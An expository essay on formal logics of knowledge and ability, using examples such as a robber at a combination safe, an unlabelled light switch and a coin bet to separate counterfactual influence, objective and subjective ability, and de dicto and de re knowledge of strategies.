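# Knowing how to act as a condition on control

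## Changing an outcome and controlling it

In the study of agency, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its power over an outcome depends partly on which actions it can take and partly on what it knows about their results. In *Know-How*, a survey of formal work on the subject, Singh traces the modern discussion to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Since the late 1960s, logicians and computer scientists have built formal languages to describe how action and knowledge are related, often using safes as examples.

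In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007) describe a banker who sets the code of a safe and leaves. A robber in the vault, who does not know the code, types one in. If it is right, the safe opens, but if it is wrong, the vault door closes and he ends up in jail. Jamroga and Ågotnes start with a five-digit code, then reduce the choice to two codes, 0 and 1, so that the whole game fits into a small diagram. In this smaller game the robber cannot back out, because he can only type 0 or 1 once the banker has chosen a code.

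Suppose the banker chose 0, so typing 0 opens the safe and typing 1 lands the robber in jail. The banker has gone and the mechanism works, so the outcome depends only on what the robber types. An agent has *counterfactual influence* over an outcome if, with everything else held fixed, a different action of its own would have changed the outcome. The robber has this influence, and he would also have it if the code were 1. He would still have it with a longer code. A five-digit code allows 100,000 entries, and a robber who types any of the 99,999 wrong ones would have opened the safe by typing the right one.

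Does he control whether the safe opens? It is hard to see who else could at the moment he types, but his influence is of no use to him. If he wants the safe open, he may as well type 0 as 1, and if he wanted to go to jail, he would have the same problem. The result depends on which digit he types, whatever he wants it to be. He has *uninformed influence*, which is counterfactual influence held by an agent that does not know which action leads to which outcome. Whether uninformed influence is already a kind of control, or what an agent would have to add to it to get control, matters in practice, for instance for people with the authority to stop an AI system they do not understand.

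### The game as a model

To answer it, we need a more exact description of the game. A *state* is one way the whole situation can be at a given moment. In each state, every agent has some actions available, all the agents choose at once, and their choices together determine the next state. Doing nothing counts as an action. The safe game has five states.

| State | Situation | Who has a choice | What follows |
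|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | No code yet | Banker: set 0 or set 1 | Set 0 leads to q1, set 1 to q2 |
| q1 | The code is 0 | Robber: type 0 or type 1 | Type 0 leads to q3, type 1 to q4 |
| q2 | The code is 1 | Robber: type 0 or type 1 | Type 0 leads to q4, type 1 to q3 |
| q3 | The safe is open | Nobody | The game stays in q3 |
| q4 | The robber is in jail | Nobody | The game stays in q4 |

A *strategy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. Jamroga and Ågotnes let it depend only on the present state, not on how the game got there, so formally it is a function that assigns to each state one of the agent's available actions. The robber has a real choice only in q1 and q2, so he has four strategies: always typing 0, always typing 1, always typing the right code, and always typing the wrong one.

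To *enforce* an outcome is to have a strategy that brings it about whatever the other agents do. The notation for "agent a can enforce φ" is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ, where φ is a statement such as "the safe is eventually open". Writing q ⊨ φ for "φ is true at state q", the definition runs:

q ⊨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ if and only if a has some strategy such that φ comes true on every course of events that can follow from q while a keeps to that strategy.

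The order matters. The strategy comes first, and it then has to survive everything the others might do.

A small change to the game shows that an agent can have counterfactual influence over an outcome without being able to enforce it. If the banker sets the code at the very moment the robber types, the robber still has counterfactual influence, because whichever pair of choices they make, he would have changed the outcome by pressing the other key. But he can no longer enforce the opening of the safe, since each key fails against one of the banker's two codes, though the safe may still open by luck. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) defines an agent as unable to ensure an outcome when, whatever the agent does, the others have some reply that defeats it. Wang adds that the reply may vary with what the agent does, so an agent's inability to ensure an outcome does not give its opponents the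 power to prevent it. The altered game is an example, because the banker cannot enforce a closed safe either.

In the original game the robber's trouble has nothing to do with what the banker may do next. The banker is at lunch. What the robber lacks is information, and the model needs one more ingredient to express that. Two states are *indistinguishable* to an agent if they look the same to it, given what it has observed. For the robber this is true of q1 and q2: the vault looks the same whatever the code is. The notation is q1 ~ᵣ q2, with r for the robber. *Knowledge*, written K, then has a simple definition:

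q ⊨ Kₐφ if and only if φ is true at every state that a cannot distinguish from q.

When the code is 0, the robber knows that the banker has chosen a code, that the safe is still shut, and that one of the two keys would open it, because all of this is true in both q1 and q2. He does not know that the code is 0, because in q2 it is 1. The definition idealises knowledge in two ways. First, no state looks different from itself, so the actual state is always among those the agent has to consider, and nobody in the model can know something false. Second, an agent that knows a statement knows everything that follows from it logically, which, as Singh points out, is unacceptable as a description of an agent with limited computational power. The second idealisation does no harm in the robber's case, because no amount of thinking would give him the code.

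Awkwardly, the definition of enforcing implies that the robber can enforce the opening of the safe, because "type whatever the code is" is one of his four strategies and it works from both q1 and q2. The definition requires only that such a strategy exist, not that the robber, who cannot tell q1 from q2, be able to follow it.

### What the word "control" covers

Some writers would say that the robber has complete control and lacks only knowledge. Luuk (2026), in the position paper *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can execute on the world, given its permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. Luuk treats knowledge separately and expresses an agent's competence, meaning its capacity for real-world impact, as IKC + KC + C, where I, K and C are scores between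 0 and 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. The scores are multiplied because intelligence achieves little without knowledge, and neither achieves anything without some way of acting. When K is zero, only C remains, which fits Luuk's claim that an agent with decisive access can have large effects while understanding very little.

On this definition, the robber's control once he is at the keypad consists of two actions. If somebody tells him the code, K increases but his control stays the same. The definition suits Luuk's purpose of limiting what AI agents can do, because an administrator can withdraw a permission without first finding out what the system knows. But a set of actions doesn't specify a relation to any particular outcome. A bank clerk who knows the code has the same control at the keypad as a robber who doesn't, although only the clerk can open the safe on purpose. Luuk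 puts that difference under knowledge and competence, not control.

*Knowledge and Control* (van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, 2011) gives a definition closer to counterfactual influence. It describes a situation by a list of true-or-false variables, each assigned to exactly one agent. The formula ◇ᵢφ means that agent i can make φ true by setting its own variables while all the others stay as they are. An agent controls a variable p when ◇ᵢp and ◇ᵢ¬p both hold, meaning that it can make p true and can also make p false. In the safe example, one variable can record the code and another the digit the robber types, so that the safe opens when the two match. The robber sets only the second, but whatever value the first has, he can make the two match or differ. He therefore passes the same test for the opening of the safe without knowing anything about the code.

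Jamroga and Ågotnes set a stricter condition, arguing that an agent with the ability to achieve something must have "enough control and knowledge to identify and execute a strategy" that enforces it. The robber can execute the right strategy, which in q1 means pressing one key, but he cannot identify it.

That sentence also puts "control" beside knowledge, much as Luuk's formula does, and the two together are called "ability". So everyone in this discussion accepts that either key is within the robber's reach and that he cannot tell which one he wants. The open question is how much one may infer from the statement that someone controls an outcome. Counterfactual influence supports the inference that the outcome would have been different had the person acted differently, but not the inference that it will be the one the person wants.

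McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that the meaning of "can" varies in the same way. They model the world as a set of machines that send signals to one another. A machine can produce a result if, with its outgoing wires cut, some sequence of signals fed in at the cut would produce it. For a person, the answer depends on where the cut is made. If it is at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If it is further in, where nerve impulses leave for the muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he never learned. If it is further in still, between the will and the part of the brain that stores his knowledge of facts, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, although he could dial the same digits if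 someone read them out. McCarthy and Hayes don't choose a single best sense of "can", because people use all of these, sometimes two in one sentence. They also say that a machine caused a result if changing its output would have prevented it. By that standard, a robber who guesses right has caused the safe to open, so "cause" requires no more knowledge than counterfactual influence does.

### From safes to logics

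The same paper uses an early example of a combination safe to show why knowledge was hard to include. A rule for a safe with a key is easy to write: if a person has a key that fits and is at the safe, then using the key opens it. The parallel rule for a combination does not work, because it is not clear what it would mean to "have" the number 34125. McCarthy and Hayes therefore add a term for the person's *idea* of the combination. Dialing the combination is not a feasible strategy for the person, who may not know it, but dialing his idea of the combination is. He knows the combination if his idea of it equals the actual combination, and it can then be proved that he can open the safe.

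Building on these ideas, Robert Moore asked in 1977 what an agent needs to know in order to be able to do something. As Singh describes it, Moore was concerned with the knowledge needed to carry out a plan, and a plan with an "if" in it, such as "If the code is 0, type 0; otherwise type 1", requires knowing whether the condition is true. Work on what agents can enforce developed separately. In 1997 Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman proposed alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, from which the ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ notation comes. ATL describes agents who always know the current state. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2002), in *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, combined the two lines of work by adding the knowledge operator K to ATL, and called the result ATEL. One of their sample formulas expresses Moore's point about safes, that if Bob knows the combination, he can open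 the safe for as long as the combination stays the same. The formula makes this knowledge sufficient for the ability but not necessary. Within a year Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, objected that an ATEL agent can use the state of the whole system in its strategy even where it ought to be uncertain about that state. An example is the robber who types whatever the code is without knowing it.

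## Not seeing the facts and not knowing what one controls

Jamroga's objection was about strategies, which may run over many steps, but the same difficulty arises in a single choice between two actions. In *Knowledge and Control*, van der Hoek and colleagues study such choices. They start with the variables that the agents set and add a description of what each agent can see. The paper contains two logics, one for each kind of ignorance. In the *partial-observability logic*, everybody knows who sets which variable, but an agent may be unable to see some of the values. In the *ownership logic*, everybody sees all the values, but an agent may not know who sets which variable.

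Both logics keep the operator ◇ᵢ for what agent i can make true by setting its own variables. Because the agent may leave them unchanged, it counts as able to make true anything that is already true. In the partial-observability logic, Kᵢφ is true if φ holds whatever the values of the variables agent i does not see, with the variables it does see kept at their actual values.

Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010), in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, call what ◇ expresses "contingent ability" and explain why it is not enough for control. Any agent can make "p is true or false" true, since it cannot be false, but no agent controls it. Counterfactual influence therefore requires ◇¬φ as well as ◇φ. Enforcing φ is harder, and Herzig (2015), in *Knowledge and action*, approximates it as ◇ᵢ□φ, where □ means that φ stays true whatever the other agents do with their variables.

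### A choice that settles the outcome

Van der Hoek and colleagues give an example with two agents and two variables, p and q, which allow four possible situations. Agent 1 sets p and sees only p, and agent 2 sets q and sees both. Suppose agent 1 wants p and q to have different values (p ↔ ¬q).

| Row | p | q | Do they differ? | Rows agent 1 can choose between | Rows agent 1 cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
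| 1 | true | true | No | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | true | false | Yes | 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | false | true | Yes | 1 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | false | false | No | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

Suppose both variables are true, as in row 1. Agent 1 can move to row 3 by making p false, and the values differ there, so ◇₁(p ↔ ¬q) is true. For all agent 1 knows, the actual row is row 2. In that row the values differ if it leaves p alone, so ◇₁(p ↔ ¬q) is true there too. Agent 1 therefore knows that it can make the values differ, so K₁◇₁(p ↔ ¬q) is true.

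Reversing the operators gives ◇₁K₁(p ↔ ¬q), which is true only if agent 1 can choose a value for p that lets it know that p and q differ. If it keeps p true, it cannot tell row 1 from row 2, and in row 1 the values are the same. If it makes p false, it cannot tell row 3 from row 4, and in row 4 the values are the same. Neither choice works, so the formula is false.

With q fixed, the value of p determines whether p and q differ. Agent 1 knows this, because it also knows that it can make them equal. So an agent can know that it has counterfactual influence over an outcome and still have only uninformed influence.

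The two formulas differ only in the order of K₁ and ◇₁. In K₁◇₁, agent 1 may choose a different setting of p for each possible value of q, while in ◇₁K₁ it has to pick one setting that works for both values. For multi-step plans, the corresponding difference is between knowing that some strategy works (*de dicto*) and knowing which one does (*de re*).

Agent 1 cannot enforce a difference because agent 2 could change q, but ◇₁K₁ would be false even if agent 2 never changed q again. Agent 2 does not have this problem, because it sees both variables and sets q, so it can look at p and give q the opposite value.

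### The unlabelled switch

Suppose an unmarked wall switch controls a lamp in another room. Let p mean that the switch is up, and let q mean that the electrician installed it upside down, so that the lamp is on when the switch is down. The lamp is on exactly when p and q differ, so the table above applies unchanged. A visitor who wants the lamp on knows that one position will light it, but she can't put the switch in either position and know that the lamp is lit.

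In the model, there is no difference between agent 1's ignorance of a fact and the visitor's ignorance of what her action does. What moving the switch does depends on the wiring, and the wiring is a fact the visitor cannot see.

This works for more than switches. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, represent a choice as a matrix with a row for each of the agent's acts, a column for each state of the environment, and an outcome in each cell. If someone doesn't know what an act does, one can list everything it might do and give each possibility its own column. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between a highway, which is fast in any weather, and a seaside road, which is slow in the rain and has a good view only in the sun. She rates the outcomes like this:

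| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she doesn't know the weather, she doesn't know what she will get by taking the seaside road, however well she knows the road itself. She can still be sure of a 5, because the highway gives her that in every column. So, given the same ignorance, ◇K can be true of one outcome ("at least a 5") and false of another ("a 7"). Not knowing the colour of the cable behind the switch does no harm if the colour makes no difference to what either position does. It only adds duplicate columns, which Garrabrant and colleagues merge.

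The two wirings are only two of the switch's four possible columns: up lights the lamp, down lights it, it is on either way, or it is off either way. If the visitor cannot rule out a dead bulb, she no longer even knows that she can light the lamp. If the bulb in fact works, she has counterfactual influence over the lamp, but K◇ and ◇K are both false.

Whoever writes the list of columns may leave some out. Garrabrant and colleagues recall a problem that Savage raised about "small worlds", simplified decision problems in which the agent knows all the possible states, acts and outcomes. The best act in a small world may not be the best in a larger, more detailed one. Similarly, if moving the switch might also set off an alarm and no column includes that possibility, the model will overstate what the visitor knows.

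### Knowledge as a larger set of policies

We can also describe what agent 1 lacks by counting the *policies*, or strategies, it could follow. In this example, a policy assigns a setting of p to each value of q, and there are four such policies.

| Policy | p when q is true | p when q is false | Do p and q differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | true | true | Only if q is false |
| Always false | false | false | Only if q is true |
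| Copy q | true | false | Never |
| Opposite of q | false | true | Always |

If agent 1 sees q, it can follow any of the four policies. If it doesn't, it can follow only the first two, which are constant. It then lacks both the policy that always makes p differ from q and the one that always makes them equal, so it can't reliably do either. K₁◇₁(p ↔ ¬q) is still true, because "opposite of q" exists as a function from q to p, but ◇₁K₁(p ↔ ¬q) is false, because no constant policy guarantees that p and q differ. Jamroga objected that ATEL let agents use functions like "opposite of q" without seeing q.

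The numbers grow quickly. With m possible actions and n possible values of a hidden fact, an agent that sees the fact has mⁿ policies and an agent that does not has m. For a five-digit safe, that is 100,000 to the power of 100,000 against 100,000, though only one policy in the larger set opens the safe whatever the code is. (Information theory measures the gain in control in bits, which gives much smaller numbers.)

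*Knowledge is Freedom*, a 2018 post on the AI Alignment Forum, turns this observation into a definition of knowledge. An agent knows a fact about its environment if, whenever it can carry out each of several policies, it can also carry out any combined policy that follows one or another of them depending on that fact. For example, someone who can push either a red button or a green one knows whether the sky is blue if she can also push red when it is blue and green when it isn't. By this definition, Agent 1 doesn't know whether q is true, because it can carry out "always true" and "always false" but cannot follow one when q is false and the other when q is true.

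The definition ties knowledge very closely to control, perhaps too closely. An agent with only one possible action counts as knowing every fact, because combining its policies can never produce one outside its set. The post concedes that this is weird, and adds that an agent could lose knowledge by committing never to follow a certain policy. If agent 1 sees q but has sworn never to choose the opposite of q, it no longer counts as knowing q, which is hard to accept. A reader suggested fixing the single-action case by also requiring that some available policy respond differently to different values of the fact. Knowledge would then be something an agent can demonstrate by acting. This doesn't help with the oath, because an agent under oath can still copy q and so already meets the added requirement.

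The post and *Knowledge and Control* also differ on whether an agent can know its own action. On the post's definition, no agent with a real choice can know what it will do, since it cannot carry out the policy "do whatever I am not doing". In *Knowledge and Control*, agent 1 sees p, the variable it sets, and so knows its value. The logic describes what an agent knows once the variables have their values, whereas the post describes an agent that has yet to choose. The version of the post's idea that still holds after these objections is the most useful one for control. In that version, seeing q gives agent 1 a way of acting that it did not have before, even though its two possible settings of p are unchanged.

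### Not knowing which variables are one's own

So far agent 1 has known that it controls the variable p, but people in organisations are not always sure what is theirs to decide. Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge point out that organisations routinely pass control from one member to another, and they model this as agent i giving a variable to agent j. The transfer leaves the variable's value unchanged. So if agent i gives p to agent j and tells nobody, agent j sees the same values as before and has no sign that it can now change p.

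In the ownership logic, agent i knows φ if φ is true under every division of the variables among the agents that fits what i knows about who sets what. In van der Hoek and colleagues' example, agent 1 again sets p and agent 2 sets q. Both agents can see that both variables are true. Agent 2 knows who sets what, but agent 1 knows nothing about this.

Agent 1 can make p false and leave q true, so ◇₁(¬p ∧ q) holds. But for all it knows, it sets both variables, only p, only q, or neither. In the last two cases it could not change p, so it does not know that it has this ability, and K₁◇₁(¬p ∧ q) is false. It does know that the two agents together can make p and q differ, because between them they set both variables however the variables are divided.

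The formula ◇₁K₁(¬p ∧ q), however, is true. If agent 1 made p false, it would see the new values and know that it had what it wanted. This is the reverse of the earlier example, where K◇ was true and ◇K was false. It also shows that ◇K means only that the agent has a choice after which it would know that the outcome had come about, not that it knows how to get the outcome. In the first example, ◇K was a good test of whether agent 1 could pick the right setting, because nothing it does to p tells it anything about q. But if the robber types the right code by luck, he sees the safe open and knows that it is open, even though he didn't know what to type.

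Agent 1 can't test whether it controls a variable by trying to set it, even though the example has no penalty for failure. The ownership logic has no failed attempts, since an agent's only options are to set its own variables. Herzig and Troquard partly fill this gap in *Dynamic languages of propositional control for protocol specification*. They treat an agent's setting of a variable as a public event, from which everybody learns that the variable belongs to that agent. An agent unsure of its powers could therefore discover them by using them, though this is less acceptable when the action opens a vault door than when it switches on a lamp.

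Herzig and Troquard also write "agent i controls q" as a variable, so not knowing whether one controls q becomes ignorance of a fact, just as ignorance of the wiring did. This makes it easier to see that K◇ can fail for reasons unrelated to ownership. They use the example of a conference that accepts a paper if at least two of three opinions on it are positive. Suppose a reviewer knows which opinion is hers but cannot see the other two. If those two disagree, her opinion decides whether the paper is accepted. But she doesn't know that she can get it accepted, or that she can get it rejected, because the other two might agree.

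### What the logics prove and leave out

For each of their two logics, van der Hoek and colleagues prove that a list of axioms and rules is *sound and complete*, meaning that the formulas one can derive from it are exactly those true in every model of the logic. One axiom of the partial-observability logic is □φ → Kᵢφ, where □ this time covers everything that all the agents together could do. If no joint choice could make φ false, then every agent knows φ. The axiom holds because some agent controls each variable, so the agents together can produce any combination of values. They cannot change who controls or sees which variables, so by the axiom every agent knows how control and sight are divided.

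They also show that, for both logics, *model checking* (deciding whether a formula is true in a given model) and *satisfiability* (deciding whether it is true in at least one model) are *PSPACE-complete*. A computer can solve both problems with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and they are as hard as any problem that can be solved this way. The memory stays small because, as Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge explain for a related logic, the program can check the possible combinations of values one at a time and discard each after checking it. This can still take a long time, since n variables have 2ⁿ combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. The logic of control without knowledge is already PSPACE-complete, so adding this kind of knowledge does not move the problems into a harder class.

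Herzig describes two limits that come with this simplicity. First, the partial-observability logic makes it common knowledge who sees which variables, so everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Second, an agent can know "p or q" only if it knows p or knows q. If it sees neither variable, it has to consider every combination of the two possible, including the one in which both are false. Herzig's example is a puzzle in which children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. The logic can describe the children before their father says that at least one of them is muddy, but not afterwards. For the same reason, it cannot describe a visitor who hears from a neighbour that either the switch is upside down or the bulb is dead.

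Later work has removed some of these limits. *A poor man's epistemic logic based on propositional assignment and higher-order observation* (Herzig, Lorini and Maffre, 2015) adds variables for whether one agent sees what another sees, so this no longer has to be common knowledge. *Epistemic Boolean Games Based on a Logic of Visibility and Control* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues) uses such variables to analyse games in which players move by changing truth values, and shows that model checking still needs only polynomial memory. Herzig handles announcements like the father's by adding a set of combinations that the public information leaves open.

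Van der Hoek and colleagues end by sketching a more general model in which an agent can be ignorant of both the variables' values and who controls them, and some variables may be controlled by nobody. In their voting example, each voter can change her vote but not her preference, and sees everyone's votes but only her own preference. She knows that she can vote honestly or lie, and she cannot infer another voter's preference from that person's vote. They give neither complete axioms nor a complexity result for this general model, and they leave the full combination of the two logics, and what groups can know and do together, to future work.

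Herzig and Troquard give complete axioms for a logic with both kinds of ignorance, and deciding satisfiability in it is again PSPACE-complete when there are at least two agents. But every change in their logic is public, so as soon as anyone makes q false, everyone knows it. They mention two cases that need a richer logic: double-blind reviewing, and a conference whose reviewers know neither which papers their colleagues are judging nor what opinions on a paper have already come in.

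## Knowing that some strategy works and knowing which one

*Knowledge and Control* covers a single round of choices. In the safe game, the banker moves before the robber, so a logic for the game must also describe how an agent's choice may depend on what has already happened. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's ATEL does this with strategies, but Jamroga objected that these may depend on facts the agent cannot see. In ATEL, even in q0, before there is a code, the robber can therefore ensure that the safe will open. Because he can tell q0 from the other states, he also knows that he can do this.

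Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, give the example of a blind man who can toggle a lamp's switch or leave it alone. ATEL can express that he knows he can ensure the lamp is on at the next moment, but not that he doesn't know which of the two actions would do so.

Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, separate two faults in ATEL. It admits strategies that the agent could not follow, and it does not distinguish an agent that knows it has a suitable strategy from one that knows which strategy that is. The first fault now has a standard fix, but that fix does not correct the second.

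### Strategies an agent can follow

A *uniform strategy* prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, call a strategy σ uniform for agent a if

σ(s) = σ(s′) whenever s ~ₐ s′.

Of the robber's four strategies, only "always type 0" and "always type 1" are uniform. The other two, always typing the right code and always typing the wrong one, require him to press different keys in q1 and q2.

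If only uniform strategies count, the robber can no longer enforce the opening of the safe from q0, just as he could not in the altered game where the banker sets the code at the moment the robber types. Setting the code earlier does not help the robber, because he never sees it.

The definition requires an assumption, which He and colleagues call standard, that an agent has the same actions available in all the states it cannot tell apart, and so always knows which actions are available. Otherwise a uniform strategy might prescribe an action that is missing in one of those states. The assumption is reasonable for the safe, because if the 1 key were missing whenever the code was 0, the robber could work out the code by looking at the keypad.

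Uniformity applies only to the agent whose ability is being tested. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025), which uses a probabilistic version of ATL, lets the opponents follow any strategy, uniform or not. This makes the test strict, but an opponent with no information may choose the most damaging reply by luck.

### After the banker has left

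If the banker sets the code to 0 and goes to lunch, the game is in q1. The uniform strategy "always type 0" opens the safe from q1, so the robber can enforce the opening of the safe. The same is true in q2 because of "always type 1". He gained this ability when the banker chose a code, although he learned nothing about which key to press. Since he has it in both of the states he considers possible, he knows that he has it.

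Uniformity rules out strategies that the agent lacks the information to carry out, but it doesn't require the agent to have the information needed to choose among the rest. If the robber found a note that said "type 0", he could follow it, but he could just as easily follow one that said "type 1".

Logicians therefore distinguish two kinds of ability. An agent has *objective ability* to bring about an outcome if it has a uniform strategy that works from the actual state, and *subjective ability* if it has one that works from every state it considers possible. He and colleagues treat the two separately, partly because one may be much harder to check by computer than the other. The rocket paper combines both in a single logic.

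The table evaluates four statements about the robber in each state of the safe game. O stands for "the safe is eventually open".

| State | Some function from states to actions secures O (ATEL) | Some uniform strategy secures O from this state (objective ability) | The robber knows that he has objective ability | One uniform strategy secures O from every state he considers possible (subjective ability) |
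|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, no code yet | True | False | False | False |
| q1, code is 0 | True | True | True | False |
| q2, code is 1 | True | True | True | False |
| q3, safe open | True | True | True | True |
| q4, robber in jail | False | False | False | False |

The entries for q3 are trivially true because the safe is already open there, so any strategy "secures" that outcome. For the outcome "the robber ends up in jail", the table is the same with the last two rows swapped. So in q1 and q2 the robber has the objective ability to open the safe and the objective ability to get himself locked up, but he lacks the subjective ability to do either.

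### Two places for "knows"

Knowing that one has objective ability and having subjective ability differ in the order of "every state" and "some strategy":

- *De dicto* knowledge: for every state the agent considers possible, there is a strategy that works from it.
- *De re* knowledge: there is a strategy that works from every state the agent considers possible.

The Latin terms, roughly "about what is said" and "about the thing", come from philosophy, where the distinction also applies to things other than strategies. A bank manager who finds the vault open in the morning may know that one of her clerks left it open without knowing which one. Herzig and Troquard write *de dicto* knowledge as Kₐ∃x p(x) and *de re* knowledge as ∃x Kₐp(x). The robber has only *de dicto* knowledge and would need *de re* knowledge.

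Moving the K is not enough to express *de re* knowledge in ATEL, although it was enough in the partial-observability logic to write ◇K instead of K◇. The K would have to go between "there is a strategy" and "on every course of events that can follow", but ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ combines these in a single symbol. Placing the K after the symbol gives "the robber has a strategy by which he will eventually know that the safe is open". This is true in q1, but only in the sense that he would see the safe open after a lucky guess.

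The subjective reading avoids this problem by building the knowledge into ⟨⟨r⟩⟩. But if ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ always means subjective ability, the language cannot express that one of the keys would in fact open the safe. An agent has uninformed influence when some action would work but the agent cannot identify it, so a logic needs both kinds of ability to describe this.

### Constructive knowledge

Jamroga and Ågotnes found a way to have both, by evaluating formulas at sets of states instead of single states. In outline, their definitions work like this:

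1. A set Q contains the states that a strategy has to cope with. A plain fact, such as "the safe is shut", is true at Q if it is true in every member of Q.
2. ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ is true at Q if a has one uniform strategy that makes φ come true on every course of events that starts in any member of Q.
3. 𝕂ₐφ, "a has *constructive knowledge* of φ", is true at Q if φ is true at the set of all states that a cannot distinguish from some member of Q.

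Ordinary knowledge, Kₐφ, uses the same set of indistinguishable states but takes them one at a time. Kₐφ is true if φ is true at {q} for each state q in that set.

Suppose again that the code is 0 and start from the set {q1}. The only other state the robber cannot distinguish from q1 is q2. To evaluate Kᵣ⟨⟨r⟩⟩O, we check {q1} and {q2} separately. "Always type 0" works from q1 and "always type 1" works from q2, so the formula is true. To evaluate 𝕂ᵣ⟨⟨r⟩⟩O, we need a single strategy that works from the whole set {q1, q2}. "Always type 0" fails from q2 and "always type 1" fails from q1, so the formula is false.

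The robber's predicament now fits into one formula, true in q1 and q2 and in no other state of the game:

Kᵣ⟨⟨r⟩⟩O ∧ ¬𝕂ᵣ⟨⟨r⟩⟩O.

The added expressive power lets the language distinguish objective ability from two kinds of knowledge about it. At a single state, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩O expresses the robber's objective ability. Adding K in front expresses *de dicto* knowledge, that some strategy works. Adding 𝕂 instead expresses *de re* knowledge of which strategy works, or subjective ability. The agent who knows and the agent who acts may also differ. If b is the banker, 𝕂ᵦ⟨⟨r⟩⟩O is true in q1 because he knows what the robber should type.

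Ordinary knowledge can be defined from constructive knowledge, so it does not need its own symbol. The definition applies 𝕂ₐ to "whatever anyone does, φ is true now" instead of to φ alone. The quoted claim is about individual courses of events, each of which begins in a single state, so φ is checked state by state, as K requires.

The two kinds of knowledge are the same for plain facts, so the robber knows in both senses that the safe is shut. They differ when a statement leaves a choice open. Under these definitions, "the code is 0 or the code is 1" is true at a set only if one of its halves is true throughout the set. Neither half is true throughout {q1, q2}, so the robber knows in the ordinary sense that the code is 0 or 1, but does not know it constructively. Similarly, in constructive mathematics, a proof of "A or B" has to prove one of the two, and a proof that something exists has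 to provide an example.

Negation causes more trouble. In this logic ¬φ is true at Q whenever φ is not true at Q. "The code is 0" is not true at {q1, q2}, so its negation is true there. So even when the code is 0, the robber has constructive knowledge that it isn't. Ordinary knowledge can't be false in this way. Jamroga and Ågotnes need a second, stronger negation to express that φ is false in every member of a set, which Herzig and Troquard regard as a drawback of an otherwise interesting solution. The problem doesn't affect 𝕂ₐ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ when φ is an outcome like O, but it is a reason not to treat 𝕂 as a general improvement on K.

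### Seeing to it that something happens

Philosophers of action had meanwhile developed a logic in which the gap for K already exists. This logic, called *stit* (short for "seeing to it that"), comes from work by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. It represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A *moment* is a point in the tree, and a *history* is a complete path through it. An agent's action at a moment narrows down the histories that are still open. In an example from *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021), Ann empties her glass of milk and so excludes every history in which the glass stays full. The formula [i]φ means that agent i sees to it that φ, which is true if φ holds on every history that i's present action leaves open.

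The symbol ◇ means something slightly different here than in *Knowledge and Control*. It doesn't mention any agent, and means only that the formula is true on some history through the present moment. So ◇[i]φ means that i could see to it that φ. Duijf and colleagues call this *causal ability*. Someone who has to pick one card from a face-down deck of 52 has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds, since she could pick any of the cards, but lacks the *epistemic ability* because she doesn't know which card it is.

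Herzig and Troquard point out that stit splits ATL's ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ into ◇ for "there is a choice" and [i] for "which ensures, whatever the others do". We can therefore write ◇Kᵢ[i]φ, which means that it is possible that i knows she is seeing to it that φ. This looks like the formula we want.

In *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, Horty and Pacuit (2017) rejected both Kᵢ◇[i]win and ◇Kᵢ[i]win as formulas for the epistemic ability to win, because of a puzzle about a coin. One agent puts a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and another agent, i, bets on which side is showing. In one version i can see the coin, and in the other she can't. She has the epistemic ability to win only if she sees it, so a formula for that ability ought to be true in the first version and false in the second. But Kᵢ◇[i]win is true in both, since i knows that one of the two bets wins however the coin lies, and ◇Kᵢ[i]win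 is false in both.

On Horty and Pacuit's treatment of knowledge, even an agent who sees heads and bets heads doesn't know that she is winning. They let an agent know things about the present moment, but nothing about which of the histories through that moment she is on. She therefore can't rule out the history in which she bets tails and loses.

Horty and Pacuit solve this by adding *action types*. An action token is a particular act at a particular moment, while a type is a repeatable kind of act, such as "bet heads". If an agent has to know of some action that it guarantees the result, they argue, "this must be the action type, not one of its various tokens". They label every token with a type and introduce a new operator, [i kstit]φ, which is true if the type of action i is performing guarantees φ at every moment she cannot distinguish from the present one. Epistemic ability is then ◇[i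 kstit]φ. The agent who sees heads has this ability to win, because "bet heads" wins at the only moment she considers possible. The one who sees nothing lacks it, because "bet heads" loses if the coin shows tails and "bet tails" loses if it shows heads.

Duijf and colleagues show that the new operator is unnecessary. They start from a model with action types and keep its moments, histories, actions and facts, but change what the agent can distinguish. Two moment-history pairs are now indistinguishable to agent i only if they were indistinguishable before and she performs the same type of action in both. An agent who bets heads therefore knows that she is betting heads. The action-type labels can then be removed from the model.

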